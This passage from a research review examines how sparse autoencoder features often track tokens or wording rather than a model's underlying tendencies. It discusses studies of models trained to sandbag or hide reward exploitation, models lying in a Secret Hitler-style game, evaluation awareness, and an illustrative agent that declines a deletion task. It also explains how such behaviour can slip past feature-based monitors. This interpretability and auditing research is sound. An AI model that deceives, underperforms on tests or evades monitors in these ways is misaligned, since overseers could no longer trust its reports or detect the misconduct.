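Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "wait" has $H = 0$, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has $H = \ln 8$, about 2.1. In trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer. In random models, $H$ was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. $H$ is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a feature for all punctuation would score well above zero. Still, the comparison suggests that features tied to one word require no learning by the language model, while broader ones mostly do.

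A word feature, such as one for "short", can reflect the statistics of text and also be something the trained model uses. When Liu and Deng removed token-like features from Gemma 2, the model's output changed considerably.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In their mildest version, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the labels of these features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Some features even had abstract labels, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

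A feature that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still learn a lot. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given concept, but the feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept while keeping its 0.8, so these features are far from random. When the directions were fully frozen, explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal JumpReLU SAE. On a test of whether features can edit one fact without disturbing others, frozen SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal BatchTopK SAEs. Some fully frozen SAEs still matched normal ones at picking out a concept with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

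Together, the two studies undermine the use of label scores as evidence that an SAE has found what the model computes, but they do less to explain why surface features arise.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept can also have its own feature but have some of its cases covered by more specific features instead. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. Features can split by form as well as by topic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if an investigator can find all the narrower features.

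Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with "s". It fires on most of these words, but on "short" a feature specific to that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction includes only a small component for "starts with s", but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it supplies about the same amount of that information. When the team removed this component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

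SAEs are trained to represent each input with few active features, which can stop a general feature from firing when a more specific one is active. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "s", so an SAE can represent the word with two features or with one that combines both directions. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combined feature requires one fewer active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with a general concept on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%. The SAE learned both correctly when they occurred independently, but when the specific concept occurred only with the general one, the general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both.

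They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They studied spelling, but warn that absorption could also affect features for bias or deception. Suppose a stock phrase about hard-coding the expected output occurs only in transcripts with cheating. A feature for the phrase could then absorb the direction for cheating, and the general cheating feature would not activate in the most obvious cases.

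### Whether a wider dictionary helps

Templeton and colleagues found features for rarer concepts in their larger SAEs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. They note that a missing feature does not mean the information is missing, because a combination of broader features can identify a place.

Making the SAE wider doesn't help with the propensity in the example with $K = 2$, because the propensity already has a feature but no place. With more features, the SAE could also learn a second version of each word feature for texts with the propensity, with a direction that combines the word and propensity components. That version would save 37 units instead of 36 without using another place. The propensity would then be spread over thousands of features that all look like word features.

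Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Extra features may also go unused. When Naihin and Stambler tripled the width of a standard SAE without raising its budget, the share of dead features rose from 77% to 89%.

Or they may go to concepts that the dictionary already covers. Michaud and colleagues considered concepts that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error on such a concept by dividing it into smaller and smaller pieces. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the error on each concept fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ features. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of size $N$ covers grows only as

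$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten times as many features would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features covered 3 million concepts because most of the other features represented a single common concept. Position in the text would be a natural candidate for such a concept because it varies gradually and is present on every token.

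Whether this happens in practice is unknown. Michaud and colleagues did not know the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real models, and when their artificial concepts varied in strength as well as position, the SAEs soon stopped subdividing them.

### Treating tokens as independent

Lubana and colleagues locate the problem in an assumption behind the whole method. Minimising a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $R$ is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior of the form

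$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

The product implies that the codes at successive tokens are independent, and that about as many features are active at the five-hundredth token as at the fifth. Yet in both language models studied, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position. BatchTopK can partly adjust for this by allowing more active features at tokens with higher scores, but it still scores each token separately.

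For a slow signal, this is expensive. In the earlier example, representing the propensity throughout a 500-token passage takes 500 places and saves one unit of error for each. If the SAE could record it once for the whole passage, a single place would save 500 units, far more than the 36 that a place saves when it goes to a word. (Averaging the activations over the passage before training has a similar effect.)

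Linking neighbouring tokens may not be enough, however. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the token-level design that encourages neighbours to have similar codes still reconstructs each token individually. Its share of high-level features was no larger than the standard SAE's.

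## Features that track the wording of a decision, not the tendency behind it

Some features respond to the phrases a model uses to state a decision. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete old customer records. The agent opens the database, writes "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this" and ends its run. A feature labelled "declining a task" fires on that sentence. It also ranks near the top of the list of features when an investigator compares runs in which the agent declined with runs in which it deleted the records.

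The investigator is looking for a propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whether or not it says so. An agent with a propensity to decline such jobs might refuse openly, but it might also ask a needless question and stop, or leave the records in place without comment. A wording feature fires on the phrases that state a decision or attitude (its articulation) and stops firing when the model words it differently. If the "declining a task" feature is a wording feature, it will miss cases where the agent declines without saying so.

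A wording feature tied to one fixed phrase is also a surface feature. One that covers several stock phrases, such as "I can't help with that" and "I'd rather not", could pass Wang and colleagues' test for high-level features, because "statements of refusal" is a coherent concept. Even a feature that fires on refusals in any wording may fire just as strongly when a character in a novel refuses something. It would then track the concept of declining rather than the agent's own tendency to decline.

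The usual comparison cannot separate these possibilities. In the runs where the agent declined, the phrase is usually present too, and in the other runs both are missing:

| | The agent declines | The agent does the job |
|---|---|---|
| **The phrase appears** | Both kinds of feature fire | Only a wording feature fires |
| **The phrase does not appear** | Only a feature for the propensity fires | Neither fires |

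Rephrasing the decision produces cases for the lower left cell, and inserting the phrase into text where the agent makes no decision produces cases for the upper right. Researchers can also test whether the feature is active before the agent states its decision, and whether steering with it changes what the agent does.

### Rephrasing the decision

In the example, the investigator changes the agent's sentence to "The records should stay where they are, so I'm stopping here" and runs the model on the new transcript. A feature that tracks the original wording should stop firing.

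Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features survive this kind of change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it is still active on a paraphrase $x'$ of a text $x$ on which it was active:

$$S_f = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,z_f(x)>0}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[z_f(x')>0\big]$$

In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, features active on at least half of the activation vectors almost always survived. Rarer features, active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors, were lost in roughly four cases out of ten, with a sensitivity of 0.65 in an SAE with 3,072 features and 0.585 in one with 12,288 features and a larger budget. Features for deception or for declining a task are probably rarer still. Huang and colleagues left the rarest features out of these averages for lack of data.

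Many of the features that disappear under paraphrase may do so for reasons that have little to do with wording. Changing the SAE's width alone made little difference, but raising its budget $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Features whose scores were closest to the cutoff disappeared on 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on 0.6%. A feature can respond to the meaning and still fail the test because another feature scored slightly higher.

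A larger budget makes features less reliable because the extra features it lets in have low scores, close to the cutoff, so a small change is enough to remove them. An investigator can allow for this by looking at the feature's score before selection. If the cutoff is 8.7 and the score falls from 9.0 to 8.6, the feature is no longer selected, but its response is nearly the same. If the score falls to 0.5, the feature probably depended on the original wording.

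Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features on new texts rather than paraphrases. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short passages that activate the feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with good labels in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters checked 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples. They judged 83% of other real examples indistinguishable.

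Only about 6% of the features with good labels therefore had this problem, but that figure comes from a favourable selection. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061 after filtering. They removed features that were too rare, or that too often stopped firing when passages were cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. The second test would have been especially likely to remove features that depend on a long stretch of context.

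High sensitivity in this experiment also does not show that a feature tracks meaning. One example is a watermelon feature, and the new texts for it contain the word "watermelon". A language model asked to imitate passages containing "not comfortable proceeding" would probably repeat the phrase, so an investigator testing for a wording feature has to forbid the original words.

### Inserting the phrase where nothing is decided

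The reverse test keeps the wording of the refusal but has the agent comply. For example, the agent could quote an email in which a colleague writes "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this", and then delete the records as instructed. If the feature fires as strongly on the quotation as it did on the refusal, the phrase is enough to activate it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran this test on features that supposedly represent reasoning. Under their definition, such a feature must fire much more on text with reasoning than on other text. It also must not fire on words like "therefore" in text without reasoning, and must stay active when someone paraphrases the reasoning.

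One study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open-weight models. For each combination, the researchers compared feature activations on 64-token pieces of explicit reasoning, such as worked solutions, with activations on pieces of general web text. They kept the 100 features that differed most by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They then took the words or short sequences that activate each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text.

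Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded to the inserted words. This range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which favours a positive result. Large effects ($d \geq 0.8$) were less common, appearing in 23% to 66% of the features (about 44% on average) in the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models or a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Still, the average effect of inserting a few words, between 0.52 and 1.47 depending on the combination, was about as large as the original difference between reasoning and web text.

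Ma and colleagues ran another test on 248 of the features that barely responded to the inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detects. They then used it to write texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and to paraphrase the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its highest value on the original passages. A paraphrase counted if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that value. None of the 248 passed as reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

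This second stage is hard to pass. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a handful was enough to fail a feature, so one that tracks reasoning nine times out of ten might fail too. Running the procedure on a feature already known to follow a concept, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how strict the test is. However, the 5% threshold makes the failures on paraphrases convincing, because a feature that had weakened only slightly would not have counted as a failure.

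*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports the same kind of feature. It ranks features by how much their activity differs between two classes of solutions, and interprets two of them. One fires on mathematical symbols, and the other on words like "think", "remember" and "must", along with common function words.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep a cue and lose the reasoning that goes with it. They write the activation as

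$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions that changes with the way the reasoning is expressed. As in the earlier calculation, a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ leaves the cue at strength $a - \lambda/2$. The squared size that it recovers from the rest is on average at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

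where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Let both parts have size 6, let the second be spread over 400 directions, and let $\lambda = 1.8$. The code then keeps the cue at 5.1 but recovers at most 0.3% of the squared size of the rest, because each direction has a typical size of only 0.3 and the cutoff is 0.9. In the earlier example with $K = 2$, the propensity lost its place because it was weak. Here it is as large as the cue and disappears because it is spread out.

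The result assumes that $g$ is random around zero, so different expressions of the same reasoning have no direction in common except the cue. If they shared another, it would be a single direction like $v_1$, and the SAE could keep it just as easily. The theorem does not settle whether propensities have such a shared direction, which is the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues present their model only as a motivation for the experiments.

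### Checking before the decision is stated

If a feature is active before the agent has written anything about declining, it can't be a response to the agent's statement that it is declining. The investigator can check this by cutting the transcript off after the instruction and measuring the feature there. The activations up to that point are the same whatever the agent writes next, so the investigator has to compare different prompts. This can be done by sampling twenty continuations of each prompt and checking whether the feature is stronger on prompts where more continuations decline.

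Much of the evidence about hidden motives comes from the text of the answer. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide that it does so. The dataset had 3,573 pairs of prewritten responses to the same prompt, one hiding the objective and one admitting it. The researcher averaged the activations over each response and passed the averages through an SAE with 65,536 features. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 43 features differed significantly between the two kinds of response.

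The researcher described two of these features. One fires on stock self-description, such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and the other fires on praise for the question. Both look like wording features. The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of only the response.

That disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real sign of concealment could have vanished in the same way. Both members of a pair share the same earlier turns, so including those turns dilutes any difference between the responses. The published code also ignores the pairing when it compares the two groups, so variation between conversations adds noise. Finally, the code gives the model each response without the question before it, so the experiment could not have found a state that precedes the answer.

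The original Llama model, which had no training in concealment, provides a control for wording. When it processed the same responses, the praise feature showed about half of the difference (0.020 compared with 0.040), and the self-description feature showed only about an eighth. A third feature showed almost none, so the difference in that feature came from the training. It has no description yet, but it would be a better place to look for something beyond the wording.

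Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response. Refusals here are responses saying that the model doesn't know the answer to a factual question. In Qwen3-1.7B, a simple classifier trained on these activations was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly than the best classifier that used only information about the question. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and too small to distinguish from noise for Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison with question-only classifiers matters because a feature that fires on the word "delete" in an instruction would also predict that the agent will decline.

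The direction that Kazei found in the Qwen model was largely about wording. The ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "as", and the model's refusals nearly all begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". An SAE for the last layer split the direction into several features, each for a style of speech. One produces that opening phrase, and others correspond to apology, official language and hedging. The feature for the opening phrase was active before all 147 refusals and before 49% of the wrong answers.

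A feature that is active before a refusal begins therefore can't only be detecting words already written, but it may be preparing the words to come. This is especially likely in the last layer, where the model is about to choose a token. The apology feature is harder to classify. It was active before 97% of the refusals, and the words it promotes suggest that "sorry" would appear. But the refusals contain no apologies, and adding the feature's direction did not make the model open with one.

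Where researchers read the activations also affects how well they can steer with them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) built steering directions for three models from different parts of the same kind of example, for behaviours such as refusing, writing with many emoji and mentioning dogs. Directions from the last token of the prompt produced the desired behaviour in 47.6% of cases on average. Directions from answers alone, averaged over their tokens, produced it in only 19.8%, although those answers visibly contained the behaviour. The prompts included an explicit instruction, such as to use emoji, so the better directions may partly represent an instruction. A tendency that the prompt doesn't ask for might be harder to read at the last prompt token.

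Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a sharper contrast in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which acted as an agent in 50 scenarios. Yap trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise autonomy and converted its weights into one steering direction that combines many features. Without steering, the agent asked the user 1.04 questions per scenario and made 0.30 other tool calls, such as running code or searching the web. Steering at every token changed this to 0.12 questions and 2.10 other tool calls. Steering only while the model read the prompt gave 0.24 and 1.16. Steering only while it generated text gave 0.74 and 0.32, which did not differ significantly from no steering.

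If a model decides while reading the prompt whether to act, features found by comparing its answers may reflect a decision it has already made. Subtracting those features would change how the answer reports the decision, but not the decision itself. In the example, the investigator would have to look for the cause of the refusal in the activations on the instruction.

But Yap's result is not a general rule. Ye and colleagues applied their directions only during generation, and many of the directions worked. Three quarters of the layers in Yap's model are recurrent, so they pass on a running summary of the text, and this may fix decisions earlier than in an ordinary transformer. Fifty scenarios are also too few to rule out a small effect. Steering at every token worked better than steering on the prompt alone, so generation probably contributes something once the prompt has set the direction.

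### Steering and watching what the agent does

For the last test, the investigator subtracts the feature's direction while the agent works and counts the deleted records. If the agent no longer writes "I'm not comfortable" but still doesn't delete the records, the feature controlled the wording. The investigator can also add the direction during jobs the agent normally does. The agent might refuse, or it might write "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this" and delete the records anyway.

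Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the activations towards refusal once, at the last token of the prompt. With a strong push, 97% to 100% of the answers opened like a refusal, but a judge counted only 30% as refusals. In most of the others, the model began with "As of" and then answered the question. The opener feature alone changed the first token to a refusal opener on all 30 questions, and a similar share turned out to be real refusals. Counting openers would therefore have greatly overstated how often the model refused.

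Pushing in the opposite direction changed behaviour more. On 30 questions that the model had refused to answer, this push removed every refusal opener. Of the new responses, 17% were still refusals and 77% were wrong answers. The opener seems to matter more for keeping a refusal going than for creating one.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering with vectors no larger than the activation vector turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals. Random vectors of the same size did so in 3% to 20% of cases, so part of the effect may come from the size of the disturbance. When Ma and colleagues steered with three of their supposed reasoning features, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Without a similar comparison with random directions, this drop could mean either that the features matter for reasoning or that the steering was too strong.

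Measures of behaviour can also mislead. Yap scored a run as autonomous if the agent asked the user nothing. At high steering strengths the agent made no tool calls in any scenario, so it would have scored perfectly while doing nothing. The persistence and risk-taking directions had their largest effects on this score, probably for the same reason, since neither made the agent much more active. The risk-taking direction predicted its trait about as well as the tool-use direction predicted its own (an $R^2$ of 0.795 compared with 0.792), but only the tool-use direction made the agent act more. Counting deleted records avoids part of the problem, provided the investigator also checks that the agent can still do jobs it has no reason to decline.

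### When the phrase is part of the mechanism

The distinction between wording and propensity can be drawn too sharply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that changing the generated tokens affects later generation, because those tokens become part of the context. Once an agent has written "I'm not comfortable proceeding with this", ending the run is a more natural continuation than deleting the records. A feature that makes the phrase more likely would then be one cause of the refusal, even though it acts through the wording.

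Kazei has direct evidence for this. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal opener, without editing its activations, turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals. Steering converted about the same share, so it may have worked entirely through the first token. But each method was tested on only 30 questions, so an observed rate of 30% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between the two methods.

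Ma and colleagues object to calling a feature for "wait" a representation of reflection, though they note that steering with it may lead to text that looks more reflective. They do not treat linguistic patterns and reasoning as opposites.

Some behaviours consist of little more than their wording. Flattery is one, and a provocative tone, for which Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a feature, may be another. An investigator interested in flattery could reasonably study the feature for praising the question from the concealment experiment. But that feature is a poor guide to a hidden objective, because a model can hide an objective without praising anyone.

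The choice of tests depends on how the investigator plans to use the feature. A monitor for refused jobs has to work even when the agent words its refusal differently or gives no reason, so the tests for rephrasing and early activity matter most. The steering test adds little here, because a feature can reliably signal a refusal without causing it. An investigator who wants to change the behaviour does need the steering test, but can accept a feature that works through a particular phrase if the effect holds on new tasks.

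An investigator can use two conditions to test whether the feature changes the agent's behaviour only by making it write the phrase. In the first, the investigator forces the phrase into the agent's output without steering, as Kazei did. In the second, the investigator steers with the feature but prevents the agent from writing the phrase or close variants of it. If the agent still leaves the records in place in the second condition, the feature affects more than the wording. If the agent leaves them in place only in the first, the feature matters because it produces the phrase.

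None of this helps unless the investigator labels the runs by the state of the database rather than by what the agent wrote. Labels based on the text would group runs in which the agent left the records alone without saying so with runs in which it deleted them, and a feature for the propensity would then look worse than a feature for the phrase.

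## What surface and wording features cost a safety investigation

An investigator whose candidate list is full of surface and wording features may spend most of their time on features unrelated to the misconduct. A feature that responds to words associated with misconduct may also raise a false alarm about a model that hasn't misbehaved. The most dangerous outcome is false reassurance, when a feature labelled for the misconduct stays inactive while the misconduct happens.

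### Time spent on irrelevant features

An audit may allow little time for each model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a small team 240 person-hours, or 48 per model, to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. If checking one feature properly took 15 minutes, checking 100 would take 25 of those 48 hours. The team did not use SAEs during the exercise, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

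An exploratory SAE analysis in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) produced a list of mostly irrelevant features. The paper studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Most of the paper's work on 37 open models did not involve SAEs. The SAE analysis used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google.

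They started from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Theirs was the normalised difference between the average activations on evaluation prompts and on deployment prompts, which imitate ordinary use:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{eval}} - \mu_{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{eval}} - \mu_{\text{deploy}} \rVert}$$

A prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens onto $v$. At the best layer, this score separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.68, which is modest but better than chance.

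They then looked for SAE features that point in the same direction as $v$. The best match had a cosine of 0.198, so it accounts for only about 4% of the squared length of $v$. In the model's 1,152-dimensional activation space, the best of 16,000 random directions (roughly the size of the dictionary, judging by its feature numbers) would have a cosine of about 0.12. The match is therefore probably not due to chance, but no single feature comes close to representing the distinction.

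To interpret the top features, Nayan and colleagues looked at the vocabulary tokens associated with each. Two features on the evaluation side were associated with digits and capital letters, two on the deployment side with fragments of text in various scripts, and a fifth with tokens that the model never uses. Only one had a readable meaning. Its tokens included "Statements" and Hindi and Spanish words for "assertion" or "statement", which fits the way many benchmarks present claims for a model to judge.

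The evaluation and deployment prompts each came in a benchmark format and a casual one, which makes it possible to see what these features respond to. The feature with the unused tokens was listed because it activated more strongly on evaluation prompts on average (23.1, compared with 15.9 on deployment prompts). But its averages ranged from 13.8 to 46.6 on the casual sets and stayed below 3 on every benchmark-style set, so it mainly responds to format. The readable feature averaged 12.3 on benchmark-style evaluations and 0.04 on casual ones, so it would miss a test written to look like a normal chat.

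These format features may still fairly describe the way many models recognise tests. Gemma 2 9B Instruct identified evaluation transcripts with an AUC of 0.676, but on the prompts that separate format from purpose it scored 0.508, close to guessing. An investigator who discarded the format features in that case would have lost most of the explanation for how the model recognises tests. Format can't be the whole explanation for the small Gemma model, though, because a probe on its activations reached 0.745 on the same controlled prompts at its best layer, and none of the features examined accounts for that.

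Larger models can produce similar lists of features. After their exercise, Taylor and colleagues applied a public SAE from the company Goodfire to Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that hides its abilities. Five of the ten strongest features on the test transcripts had labels about grammatical particles, conjunctions or formatting characters. One of these, labelled as being for Indonesian and Malay particles, was among the ten strongest features on 525 transcripts.

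None of these studies timed the work, so we can only guess how much time investigators lose to surface and wording features. Lost time is also the easiest problem to notice, because an investigator who reads fifty labels about punctuation knows the search is going badly.

### False alarms

Sandbagging means hiding ability in a test. It could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied it through a game between two teams. The red team trained five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers measure a model's true ability. The blue team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing the password, and it classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

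The SAE work came after everyone knew the answers. The results look promising at first. On all 100 ordinary instructions unrelated to the tests, Cedar's ten strongest features included one labelled as explaining a programming error. In Oak, the other sandbagging model, a feature for rejecting the user's request was among the ten strongest on 60 of the instructions. Neither feature was in the overall top ten for the original Llama model, where more of the top features concerned mathematical reasoning and correct answers.

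During the tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request". The model never explicitly refused anything in these tests. The feature was not among its top 20 on ordinary instructions, so something about the tests activated it. It was more active in the original model than in Oak, and it was not in Cedar's top ten, so an investigator who took it as a sign of sandbagging would have suspected the wrong model.

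One possible reason is that some of the tests were hacking challenges, whose vocabulary resembles that of requests the model refuses. Another is that the model may have represented a reason to refuse and then done the task anyway. Checking whether the feature activates on harmless text about hacking would help distinguish these explanations, but in either case the model was not hiding its abilities.

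Taylor and colleagues also looked at a feature with a more relevant label, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Its strength rose more from ordinary instructions to tests in Cedar than in the original model or in Cedar with the password. However, on ordinary instructions it was 1.01 units lower in Cedar than in the original, and the difference on the tests appeared only after adjusting for this gap. The feature's strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar sandbagged on each test.

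The result for Oak is worse. After a similar adjustment, the feature was more active in Oak than in the original Llama model, but about equally active with and without the password. Oak does not sandbag when it has the password, so the feature must have been responding to something else, perhaps a side effect of the fine-tuning.

The blue team could not have made most of these comparisons, because it had neither the original Llama 3.3 model nor the password. Its only trusted reference was a smaller model, and features from one model's SAE generally do not correspond to those from another's. Without a baseline, a feature about errors or refusals looks suspicious wherever it appears.

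No one knows how often this would happen. The game's three benign models came from other original models, and the researchers had no SAEs for them, so the only benign model they could check was the original Llama. It produced a misleading top feature, but one model is too few to estimate a rate. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

### False reassurance

A false alarm usually leads to more checks, some of which may clear the model, while an inactive feature gives an investigator a reason to stop checking.

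DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as related to deception fire when a model lies. They wrote the transcript of a political game, based on the party game Secret Hitler, in which the model secretly leads the Fascist side. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know its allegiance, and the model will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

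The researchers examined Gemma 2 with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier public collection. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features they expected to fire, only the one for secrecy in interactions did so reliably.

Next they tried to stop the lying by adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's steering tool. They used a version of the game with Snails and Slugs in place of political parties. The model was the leader of the Slugs, and it kept claiming to be a Snail even with these features at their minimum. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

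If the deception features actually respond to wording, that would explain why they don't activate when a model lies. Accusations, confessions and crime plots contain words about deception, so a labelling model that sees such texts will write "deception" in the label. A successful lie, such as "I am a Liberal", contains none of those words, and an honest player could write the same sentence. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying depends on a computation spread over many features.

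The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it has several weaknesses. The researchers call their results preliminary and do not report how often each feature fired, or how the same features behaved when a player told the truth. They also prompted the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. The game has a law against lying, but nothing enforces it, and a feature for real-world deception might not respond to lies told in a game.

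The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the features may have already been inactive in Llama, as similar ones were in Gemma. If so, turning them down would remove very little. The banana test shows that steering can suppress a topic, but suppressing a topic is much closer to changing wording than to changing a decision to lie. A better control would have been a feature already known to change the model's behaviour.

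Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty. How much reassurance it should give depends on how often the feature fires on known lies. Let $s$ be that rate, and let $f$ be the rate at which it fires on honest answers. When the feature is silent, the odds of a lie become

$$\frac{P(\text{lie} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

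Suppose the investigator starts with a 30% suspicion that an answer is a lie, and the feature fires on 1% of honest answers. If it fires on 90% of lies, then seeing it not fire lowers the suspicion to about 4%. If it fires on only 10% of lies, the suspicion falls only to 28%, which tells the investigator almost nothing. The feature's label doesn't give $s$, the share of lies on which it fires. Someone has to measure that on lies of the relevant kind, and the game at least supplies a set of them.

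DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with another scenario, in which Llama models acted as stockbrokers and could trade on inside information. They gave the models 149 prompts and compared SAE activity when the model made the trade with activity when it refused. When they plotted the activity in two dimensions, without using any labels, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

This separation could also come from the form of the responses. The features that differed most in the smaller model had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains order syntax that a refusal lacks. These features would probably fire on lawful trades too. To detect insider trading rather than trading in general, the researchers would have to compare illegal trades with legal ones.

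### Where the SAE found relevant features quickly

OpenAI's study of persona features is the strongest counterexample. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and found a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or suppress the resulting misalignment. They wrote that SAEs had let them make progress faster than simpler methods of studying activations would have.

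The useful features were near the top of the list. When the team ranked features by increase in activity, the toxic persona feature came 10th, and three features for sarcasm came 31st, 55th and 89th. The lowest-ranked of the ten features chosen for close study came 573rd. Reading the labels in order would have been slow, but the team did not need to because they tested 1,000 candidates automatically by steering with them. Steering also identified features that an investigator might have skipped, such as one for first-person narrative and one for miscellaneous fiction.

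The ten features captured more than syntax or wording. Many stayed active over long stretches of a document, and the particular words they fired on had no obvious connection to the concept. The toxic persona feature also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in which the user asks the model to adopt a character.

The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the team fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activity rose with only 5% malicious code or bad health advice in the mixture, while the standard misalignment test still gave a score of zero. The test first showed misalignment when bad data made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the mixture. In the main set of experiments, the feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this perfect result is less surprising because the team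 had ranked the feature using some of those same models.

The researchers considered this an easy case because they knew the behaviour in advance, a grader could spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also had prompts that often brought out the behaviour, and one SAE still suited both models. Because the training data was narrow and the behaviour was prominent, misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes.

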